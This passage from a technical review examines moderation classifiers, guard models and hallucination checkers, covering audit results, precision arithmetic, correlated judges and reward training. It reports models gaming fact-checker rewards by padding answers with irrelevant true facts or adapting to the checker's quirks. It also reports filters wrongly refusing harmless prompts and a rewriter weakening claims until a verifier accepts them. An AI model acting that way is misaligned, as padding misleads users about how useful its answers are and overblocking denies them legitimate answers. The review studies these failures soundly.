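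*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The audit sent them more than five million queries in 2024, using posts and comments rather than assistants' answers. The table compares errors on Civil Comments, which contains longer comments with mostly explicit abuse, and on the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), where more of the hate is implied. About half of each set is hateful.

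| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

Every service missed more implied hate than explicit hate. Google's miss rates were low, but it also flagged at least half of the harmless text. A third dataset, ToxiGen, contains mostly machine-written statements that insult a group without using slurs, such as one linking people's worth to the melanin in their skin. Perspective missed 75% of ToxiGen's hateful statements and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. The audit lists OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, but its other figures for the service imply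 about 54%.

Words that name a group caused many of the false alarms. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. To isolate the effect of such words, the auditors replaced the name of a majority group with that of a minority in otherwise identical sentences. Using "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. The broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, and terms for Latin Americans often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

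The detectors probably learned this from their training data. In HateXplain, another of the audit's datasets, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral minority terms had a hate label. A classifier trained on such data can do well by treating a group's name as evidence of hate, much as OpenAI's earlier models did with the phrase "all immigrants".

The auditors also read about 2,000 errors and sorted them by apparent cause. These are the main kinds relevant here, with the lowest and highest shares among the five services:

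| Kind of error | Share of that service's errors of the same type |
|---|---|
| False alarm: descriptive statement | 9% to 35% |
| False alarm: neutral sentence that names a group | 6% to 27% |
| False alarm: reply that argues against hate | 6% to 9% |
| False alarm: slur reclaimed by the group it targets | 0% to 10% |
| False alarm: dialect | 1% to 7% |
| Miss: implied hate | 19% to 28% |
| Miss: group named indirectly or in code | 8% to 15% |
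| Miss: positive words such as "lucky" or "brave" | 4% to 9% |

A reply that argues against hate speech often has to repeat some of it, so a detector that reacts to individual words will flag both the hateful message and the reply. For the same reason, it may flag an assistant's explanation of why a stereotype is false.

These shares depend on the auditors' judgment as well as the services' behaviour. The auditors judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's were actually hateful, so the datasets had made the services look somewhat worse than they were. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), a separate audit of four services, also found unfair differences between groups, but its stronger finding was that the services' classifications were not robust to changes in the text.

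### Whether newer guard models repeat these errors

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard, OpenAI's newer moderation service, Perspective and four general-purpose models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had judged whether each post used the slur to insult or in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or friendship.

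The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority view. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every system did worse than chance on posts containing the n-word. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have beaten every system except GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service, and those two beat it only after receiving extra instructions. Perspective was among the weakest at recognising reclaimed uses, so there has been only a little progress since 2017.

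The guard models were at a disadvantage in this test because the annotators had been told to assume that each post's writer belonged to the group, information the detectors didn't have. WildGuard's makers also designed it for requests to an assistant, not posts like these. The errors still matter for assistants, mainly when a filter screens messages from people who use these words about themselves, or answers that quote the words.

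When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the scores it gave insulting posts also fell, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed uses. Most of the improvement came from flagging less of everything, which an operator could have achieved by raising the threshold.

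Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, looked at identity terms in sentences from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. Both models and a third, MD-Judge, flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men.

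These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. The researchers measured them on sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, which explains why the rates are so high. On 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model called only 1.5% to 4.2% unsafe. The sentences about each group also differed in content. A simple list of sexual words matched 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people, so the guard models may have been reacting to the subject matter. Changing only the group's name in each sentence, as Hartmann and colleagues did in their 2025 audit, would separate the effect of the name from that of the subject matter.

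Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. That figure can't serve as a false alarm rate, because the researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, and they asked the students whether to remove text from a collection rather than whether an assistant should write it.

Together, the tests suggest that newer guard models still react too strongly to particular words. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged many harmless prompts with alarming wording, and Chance and Chang found the same tendency with slurs. It is less certain that the newer models are biased against text that merely mentions a group. Newer models also still miss abuse. OpenAI's newer service gave near-zero hate scores to many posts that community members considered derogatory.

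### Dialect and other languages

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review reports that Perspective flags African-American English disproportionately. Jigsaw has published so little about its annotators that outsiders can't tell whether the disparity came from who the annotators were, what instructions they had, or which comments they saw. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites similar findings for the detection of harmful content more generally, even when the text doesn't mention race.

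*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in the reward models used in training. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language than on matching texts in mainstream English, and often scored the African American Language texts lower. Reward models and guard models do different jobs, but both learn from human or machine judgments of text, so guard models probably have some similar bias. None of these studies measures it in a current guard model.

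Evidence on other languages is just as patchy. According to the 2026 review, Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the English equivalent at 0.97. A single threshold would therefore block too much text in one language and too little in another.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 27B, a newer model, flagged 6% of misinformation prompts in English, 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. Because the prompts contained misinformation, not abuse, and the model missed nearly all of them even in English, the figures are weak evidence of how it handles insults in Igbo. An operator serving several languages would have to test toxicity detection in each one, with speakers of that language labeling the examples.

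## What probability and theory say about screening

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common bad answers are, and test sets often contain a far higher proportion of them than ordinary traffic does.

### One bad answer in a thousand

In an example with invented figures, an assistant gives a million answers, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are toxic. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of the toxic answers and 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, so its precision is about 8%.

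If π is the share of bad answers, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, uses this formula to report precision at a stated π. The detector in the example would have a precision of 83% if 5% of answers were bad, and 99% if half were. Overlooking π is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites work showing that some common summaries of a classifier, such as the ROC curve, don't change with π, so they can't reveal the problem.

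A precision of 8% may be good enough for a monitor. A reviewer would find one toxic answer in every 12 flagged answers, compared with one in every 1,000 picked at random. A filter with the same precision would block 11 good answers for every toxic one.

The hypothetical detector is also better than some real ones. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of a fine-tuned safety classifier so that it wrongly flagged at most 1% of safe texts. At that threshold, the classifier caught 40% of unsafe texts on average, but only 13.8% when it reasoned before giving a verdict. With those recall rates, precision in the example would fall to about 4% and 1.4%. A hallucination detector that reasoned first caught 35.4% under the same limit.

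Reasoning improved overall accuracy but pushed scores towards 0 and 1. In one case, a model's "unsafe" probability for a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Once wrong verdicts have scores as extreme as right ones, raising the threshold no longer separates them. Combining the scores produced with and without reasoning kept much of the strengths of each.

### Twenty true claims

Fact-checkers have a different problem because they make many judgments about each answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, all true, and a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims (these figures are also invented). If its mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole answer passes is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A filter that blocked any answer with a flagged claim would block about 64% of such answers. For the filter to block only 5% of them, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about 0.26%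 of true claims.

In practice, a checker's mistakes probably cluster. If a search misses the one page that covers a subject, the checker may flag every claim about that subject. Clustering lets more good answers through, up to 95% in the extreme case where the checker flags either all 20 claims in an answer or none.

The operator could instead block only answers with at least two flagged claims. If the checker's mistakes were independent, 74% of the all-true answers would then pass. But an answer with one false claim would pass too, unless the checker also flagged another claim by mistake.

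### When blocking is worth it

Whether to block an answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the answer is bad, C_F the cost of blocking a good answer and C_M the cost of letting a bad one through. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and letting the answer through has an expected cost of pC_M. Blocking is cheaper when pC_M > (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

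p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. In the first example, a flagged answer has about an 8% chance of being toxic, so blocking every flagged answer makes sense only if a miss is more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

The harm from a screening mistake varies from answer to answer, since a wrong dose of medicine matters more than a wrong film director. It also depends on what the software does with a flag. Putting a warning on a good answer usually harms the reader less than blocking it, which justifies a lower threshold for warnings than for blocking.

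*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) applies the same argument to monitors that insert a low-confidence tag when a step in a model's reasoning looks wrong. If the tag raises accuracy by G after a real error and lowers it by D after a false alarm, the monitor helps only when its precision exceeds D / (G + D). This threshold varied considerably between models.

The blocking rule works only if p is a real probability, and a guard model's score often isn't. Huang and colleagues compared predicted risks for unfinished answers with the share of continuations that a judge model called unsafe. On one set of prompts, with Qwen3-8B writing the answers, the average squared error was 0.115 for the best existing detector and 0.014 for their own ProbGuard, which means typical errors of about 0.34 and 0.12. Scores that are typically off by 0.34 are of little use to an operator with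 a threshold of 0.1. However, ProbGuard had an advantage because it was trained to predict the same kind of estimate it was tested against.

Labelled examples can correct some of a model's overconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that fast judging models were overconfident by up to 40 percentage points. Fitting a single correction on separate test items reduced their calibration error to 6.2 points or less on every benchmark.

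### Adding a second detector

Suppose the operator in the first example sends all 10,890 flagged answers to a slower judge with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the first detector's, it keeps 810 of the 900 correct flags and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones. Precision rises from 8% to 62%, and the judge processes only about 1% of the traffic. But the number of toxic answers that get through rises from 100 to 190, because the judge wrongly clears 90 and never receives the 100 that the first detector missed.

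*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, states that when two independent stages must both flag an item, their recalls multiply, and so do their false positive rates. In the example, the combined recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%. The survey adds that the gain disappears if the second stage copies the first one's mistakes. The table shows the results if the judge repeats the first detector's verdict on some of the flagged answers and assesses the rest independently.

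| Share of flags on which the judge repeats the first verdict | Toxic answers still flagged | Good answers still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| 10% | 819 | 1,449 | 36% |
| 50% | 855 | 5,245 | 14% |
| 100% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Even 10% copying nearly triples the number of good answers flagged. Estimates that assume independence are therefore likely to be far too optimistic.

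### Detectors that share blind spots

Real models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

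Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a separate preference test, where its accuracy was much higher.

Choosing more varied models doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the errors they shared. Models also share errors on factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

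A second stage may therefore be more useful for saving money than for improving accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a system that sent only uncertain cases to a large judge, which cut costs by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% in accuracy. In the guide's own results, such combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with ideal thresholds, because the second model made errors on the same cases as the first. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the operator controls the cost by widening or narrowing the range of first-stage scores sent to the second stage.

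When several detectors check the same answer, the rule for combining their results greatly affects both how many errors they catch and how many false alarms they raise. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests ways of detecting made-up citations by looking each one up in three sources. One rule flagged a citation if at least one source failed to confirm it. This caught 83.5% of the fakes but also flagged 72.9% of the real citations. A rule that required all three to fail caught 25.1% of the fakes and flagged 4.9% of the real ones.

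*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of detectors aren't enough to calculate how often all of them will miss the same answer. An operator has to count these joint failures on labelled examples.

### When detecting hallucination is possible in principle

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector can always eventually determine if a model hallucinates. Their framework has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of true statements. The detector sees true statements from the actual world one at a time and can check which statements the model would make. It succeeds if its verdict stays correct from some finite point on.

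Here is an invented example of how this can fail. An assistant claims that a hotel has a room for every number anyone mentions. The hotel may have any finite number of rooms, or it may be endless, in which case the assistant is right. The detector is given only true statements, such as "Room 12 exists". If no new rooms appear for long enough, it has to conclude that the hotel is finite and the assistant is hallucinating, because otherwise it would be wrong about finite hotels. But room 13 may appear later. In an endless hotel, such gaps can recur forever, and the detector returns to the wrong verdict during each one, so it never settles on the right verdict.

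Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when the detector could identify the actual world from those statements. Older results by Gold and Angluin show that this is impossible for most collections of worlds. (The paper's own example, sets of multiples, is a mistake. The smallest number in the list eventually identifies the set, so detection is possible there. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

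The result changes if the detector also sees false statements marked as false, because it then only has to check whether the assistant would make any of them. In a finite hotel, the detector eventually sees a statement such as "Room 41 exists" marked false and catches the assistant that would make it. This strategy works for every countable list of worlds.

Fact-checking an assistant may still work despite the negative result, which concerns whether a model ever hallucinates. A filter judges one answer at a time and can often consult a document or a search engine. Many practical detectors also train on labelled errors already. Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection is harder in practice than in their framework, because the framework leaves out prompts, mislabelled data and limits on computing power. That is fair for mislabelled data, but it doesn't account for the extra evidence that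 real checkers can use.

The positive result doesn't guarantee a good detector either. It sets no limit on how long "eventually" can take, and the paper leaves open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong labels. Wrong labels are a practical concern because Valjakka and colleagues found faulty answer keys in hallucination benchmarks.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions and for specially constructed models, no efficient output filter can be guaranteed to catch every harmful answer. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three toxicity classifiers that did well in tests and proved that all three still had gaps. Neither result shows how often a filter on an ordinary assistant will fail.

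### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

A fact-checker would have fewer errors to catch if a model answered "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it scores about 64 instead of 60 and gives about 36 wrong answers. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

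*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), by the same researchers, develops the argument. It proposes telling the model in the question that a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then gives a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t = L / (1 + L), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3. This is the blocking rule applied by the model to its own answer, with a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and L for a miss.

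Partial credit for uncertainty doesn't always remove the incentive to guess. HaluCheck gives half a point for "uncertain" on a true-or-false question. The more likely of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of being right, so answering "uncertain" never raises a model's expected score.

The *Nature* article also tests a simple filter on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The reported scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% of questions, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. A ranking by accuracy would therefore place GPT-5 lower with the filter than without it. With a penalty of one point per error, however, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the question stated the penalty, the filter improved all four models' scores.

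Kalai and colleagues proved that a language model will make errors after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text, even if that text contains none. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, its hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, as they tend to be at this stage, though later training can change those probabilities.

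OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explicitly rejects the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain. A system that looked up a fixed set of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be a very useful assistant. Even with web search, the incentive to guess remains whenever the results are inconclusive.

The experiment shows that the proposed scores would favour a developer who adopted this filter. It changed the prompts and the scoring but trained no models, so it does not show that new scoring rules would make deployed assistants more honest. Users rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them, so an assistant in ordinary use would still have to estimate that.

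## Experiments with filters switched on and with their scores used in training

To measure a filter's effect on an assistant, researchers have to run the same assistant with and without it. The best comparisons use the same answers in both conditions, so that only the filter differs, and have people or an unrelated detector judge them. If a product deletes every claim that its fact-checker rejects, and a researcher grades the remaining claims with the same fact-checker, the answers will get nearly full marks even if the fact-checker is poor.

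### Toxicity filters in 2021

Two studies from 2021 tested filters on older language models, which continued a piece of text instead of chatting. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter kept the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the least toxic one if none passed. The team generated 25 continuations of each opening and measured the share of openings for which Perspective API scored at least one continuation above 0.5. The filter cut this share from 87% to 31% for toxic openings and from 44% to 5% for harmless ones.

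The filter had its own classifier, so Perspective wasn't both filter and grader, an arrangement that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. The two detectors weren't fully independent, though, because the filter was trained on comments released by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective.

At least three people rated each continuation, with 300 continuations from each version of the model, and their toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores. But after the strongest measures, the raters judged most of the text that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. This is partly the base-rate effect, because the measures had made toxic text rarer.

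Welbl and colleagues also tried removing toxic documents from the training data, using Perspective scores both to select the documents and to evaluate the results. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The model trained on them predicted ordinary text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its predictions worsened most for text about women and ethnic minorities and for tweets in African-American English. Of its continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay".

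The output filter seemed to do much less damage of this kind, but the researchers proved that their measure can hardly detect such damage. They used the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability, and it rose by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. If every text has at least a probability ε of getting past the filter, the loss on a text of n tokens can't rise by more than −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that let through only one in a hundred texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.05 per token, from about 3.4 with no filter.

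Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, gave GPT-2 the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in mainstream English. Crowdworkers then chose between the model's ordinary continuation and one produced with a detoxification method. One of the four methods was a filter that picked the least toxic of ten continuations. All four made the text less toxic but usually less fluent, and quality fell further when the tweet was in African-American English. The largest decline was in how well the continuations stayed on topic. For example, after a tweet about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, the filtered text was about heaven.

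The study used only 100 prompts, too few to measure the gap precisely. Its explanation is plausible, since all four methods learned from comments that were often labeled toxic when they contained dialect or named minority groups. These filters at least replaced a rejected draft with another one, whereas a user gets no answer when a present-day filter wrongly blocks it and shows an apology.

### Guard models switched on and off

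*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question written by the developer. The researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, answer 970 prompts, stored the answers, and worked out what a user would have received under three set-ups. The first had no filter. The second blocked any prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The third blocked prompts scored at 0.9 or more, let through those below 0.3, and had Jev check the answers to the rest.

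| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Prompt filter | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Prompt filter with review of some answers | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

This design isolates the filter's effect well because the answers are the same throughout and the labels "harmful" and "harmless" come from existing test sets, not from Jev. A prompt counts as "answered" whenever a reply without a stock refusal phrase reached the user. One researcher read 40 unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe, so the counts somewhat overstate how much harm the filter prevented.

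The results also depend on the prompts and the model. Of the harmful prompts, 520 come from AdvBench, whose requests are so openly harmful that Jev gave them an average score of 0.98. The third set-up still let through 18.5% of the 200 harder ones from XSTest. The model answers 73% of harmful prompts, which leaves a filter far more to catch than a well-trained assistant would. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that guard models and activation probes catch the requests a model refuses more often than the ones it answers, so part of a filter's recall duplicates the model's own refusals. However, the harmless prompts also come from XSTest and were written to set off filters, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals than the table shows.

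The third set-up refused fewer harmless prompts than the second because it blocked prompts at a score of 0.9 instead of 0.5. "What is suicide?", for example, scored 0.59, so the second set-up blocked it and the third didn't. The third set-up's review of answers increased refusals. Without it, at the same thresholds, the system would have refused 4 harmless prompts instead of 10 and answered 47 harmful ones instead of 40. A single prompt filter with a better threshold performed almost as well as the best version of the third set-up, whose small advantage wasn't consistent on held-out prompts.

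The review was not very accurate. It covered 79 answers and blocked 13, of which a researcher judged 7 harmful and 6 safe. Jev received only the answer at this stage, not the question, and it blocked replies about staging a massacre for a TV show and choking an opponent in judo. A guard that judges the answer may do better with a different design. *Safe responses matter* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports that its output-aware guard, OutGuard, refused fewer harmless XSTest questions than any of the guards it was compared with.

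In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), the output filter received the harmful request and the answer. Across eight models, the filter cut the success rate of harmful requests from 24.6% to 3.6% in the control condition. When the models worked as agents that retrieved web pages, the rate fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. The filter's false positive rate was 7–9% in the control condition but 21–25% for the agents. An operator who adds web search may therefore have more harmful answers to catch and also have more harmless answers blocked by the same filter.

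Tests on single prompts can't measure harm that builds up over a conversation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a second model that follows the whole exchange and can filter a reply, have the assistant rewrite it, or redirect the conversation. The paper reports using it for small talk, autism therapy at home, and calming pupils in schools. In such settings, each reply may be acceptable while the assistant slowly drifts into giving advice it shouldn't.

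### Checking and rewriting factual answers

A fact-checker's verdict can trigger a repair instead of a refusal. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two early methods. RARR finds unsupported claims and revises them using evidence, while trying to keep the author's meaning. Chain-of-Verification has the model answer checking questions separately from its draft, so that the draft's wording influences the answers less. The survey recommends reporting both how many claims gain support and how much of the original's supported content survives. A trial that reported only the fall in errors would favour methods that delete anything doubtful.

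*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of repairing the 3,014 claims, out of 7,926, that the same verifier had flagged. Deleting every flagged claim kept 62.0% of all claims. Replacing flagged claims with text from the source document, where possible, kept 71.6%. Having a model rewrite them, with source text as a fallback, kept 79.3%.

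Even the last method deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 flagged claims, more than half. The software sent every flagged claim to the rewriting model for repair, but the model produced only 1,686 rewrites, and only 913 of those passed a final check. The percentages measure how much text remained, not how good it was, since false claims could remain and true ones could be deleted.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives more detail about what rewriting does to true and false claims. In this system, a verifier rejects claims and a rewriter changes them. An audit found 284 hallucinations among the claims in the first drafts. The final answers still contained 76 rejected claims:

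- 49 were real errors. The system had failed to fix 26 of the original hallucinations, and its corrections had introduced another 17 errors.
- 27 were claims that had been correct until the verifier rejected them and the rewriter changed them.

The paper reports a roughly tenfold fall in hallucinated content, which matches the drop from 284 to 26 unfixed hallucinations. Counting all 49 real errors, the fall is closer to sixfold, which is still a large improvement. But the rewriter also did new damage. In 15 cases, the verifier rejected a correct claim and the rewriter turned it into a false one. In another 11, the claim was medically defensible but the guidelines didn't support it, and the rewriter weakened it until the verifier accepted it.

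The verifier's approval is therefore a poor measure of success. The verifier may accept a claim because the error is gone, because the new wording is too weak to reject, or because it missed the error. The audit corrects for some of this by examining the rejected claims, but the count of 76 leaves out any false claims that the verifier accepted. Rewriting is also harder than detection. Almost all the models that Qiu and colleagues tested were much worse at locating and correcting errors than at detecting them.

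A product that may rewrite an answer can't stream it, so the user has to wait for the draft, the check and the new version. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time VeriScore needs from about two minutes per answer to less than five seconds by running its searches and model calls in parallel. The checking models ran on 32 NVIDIA H100 chips. A system that also checks each new version would add the checking delay every time.

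### Marking doubtful claims for the reader

A product can also mark the doubtful parts of an answer instead of changing them, but this helps only if readers then judge the answer better. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes "error verifiability" as a separate quality of answers. In its first method, one model extracts the claims from an answer and another labels each as correct, incorrect or not verifiable. The method then rewrites the answer to show readers these labels. A second method rewords the answers the model is least confident about, so that they express uncertainty.

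The method treats the labelling model as an "oracle", meaning that it assumes the model's verdicts are right. A deployed detector makes mistakes, and its misses may matter more to readers than its false alarms. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built activation probes that caught 56% of a model's hallucinated claims, with 85% precision. If a product used these probes to highlight false claims, it would mark 56 of every 100 and miss the other 44. It would also mark about 10 true claims.

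The unmarked text would contain a smaller share of errors than the whole answer, so readers could reasonably trust it a little more. But a reader who assumed that someone had checked the unmarked claims would accept all 44 errors. An experiment with readers therefore has to count the errors they miss in unmarked text as well as the ones they notice because of the marks. If it covered only marked claims, highlighting could look useful even when it made readers less careful overall.

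### Rewarding a model for its fact-checker score

Developers can also change the model itself by using a detector's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

As with FActScore, the easiest way to get a high accuracy score is to say less. Rewarding the number of correct facts removes that incentive but creates an incentive to add facts that are irrelevant to the question. In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

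Their reward for an answer with T claims, F of them supported, is

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one written by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

The researchers added the 1 in the first term to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. An answer with a single claim scores 1/2 if the claim is correct, while an answer with 50 claims, all correct, scores 50/51, or 0.98. This may be why training on the first term alone didn't shorten the answers. The table shows averages over six sets of questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and versions trained with different rewards. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each version's answers against the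 original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

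The version trained for accuracy and detail had the highest accuracy but the lowest preference rate. The researchers found that it had padded its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant.

The relevance term reduced this problem but can't fully prevent it. With μ at 0.1, as in the main experiment, the bonus offsets an accuracy gap of at most 0.1. Suppose an on-topic answer has 8 supported claims out of 10 and a digression has 30 out of 30. With no weight on detail, the on-topic answer scores 8/11 + 0.1, or 0.83, and the digression scores 30/31, or 0.97. Digressions that extreme must have been rare enough in training for the small bonus to work.

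The training method also mattered. Chen and colleagues trained another version on pairs of answers that were within about 10% of each other in length, with the more accurate answer marked as preferred. It reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues used partly different tools for training and testing. Their fast version of VeriScore supplied the rewards, and the original version, which runs on different models, did the final scoring. For judging relevance, they replaced the much smaller model used in training with GPT-4o. But both versions of VeriScore extract claims and search for evidence in much the same way, so a writing style that scores well on one would probably score well on the other. They didn't have people check any of the results because of the cost, and they acknowledge that the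 model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

Another weakness of scoring the whole answer is that true sentences get the same reward as the false ones next to them. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence and combines those scores with a reward for a correct final answer. *FARCA* (2026) also considers how reliable each verdict is, since a fact-checker that wrongly rejects a true statement would train the model not to make that statement.

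*KuaFu* (2026) reports a stronger test, though on a narrower task. Its model answers questions about long records of users' behaviour, and its training reward penalises four kinds of error, including invention and omission, and also scores completeness. On 1,000 questions, the share of answers that a stronger, independent model judged to contain invented content fell from 33.5% to 4.5%. Completeness stayed at about 91.5%, so the model had not simply learned to say less, and human evaluation showed the same trend. The judge can consult the records, so these answers are much easier to check than an assistant's claims about the world.

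### Rewarding a model for passing a guard model

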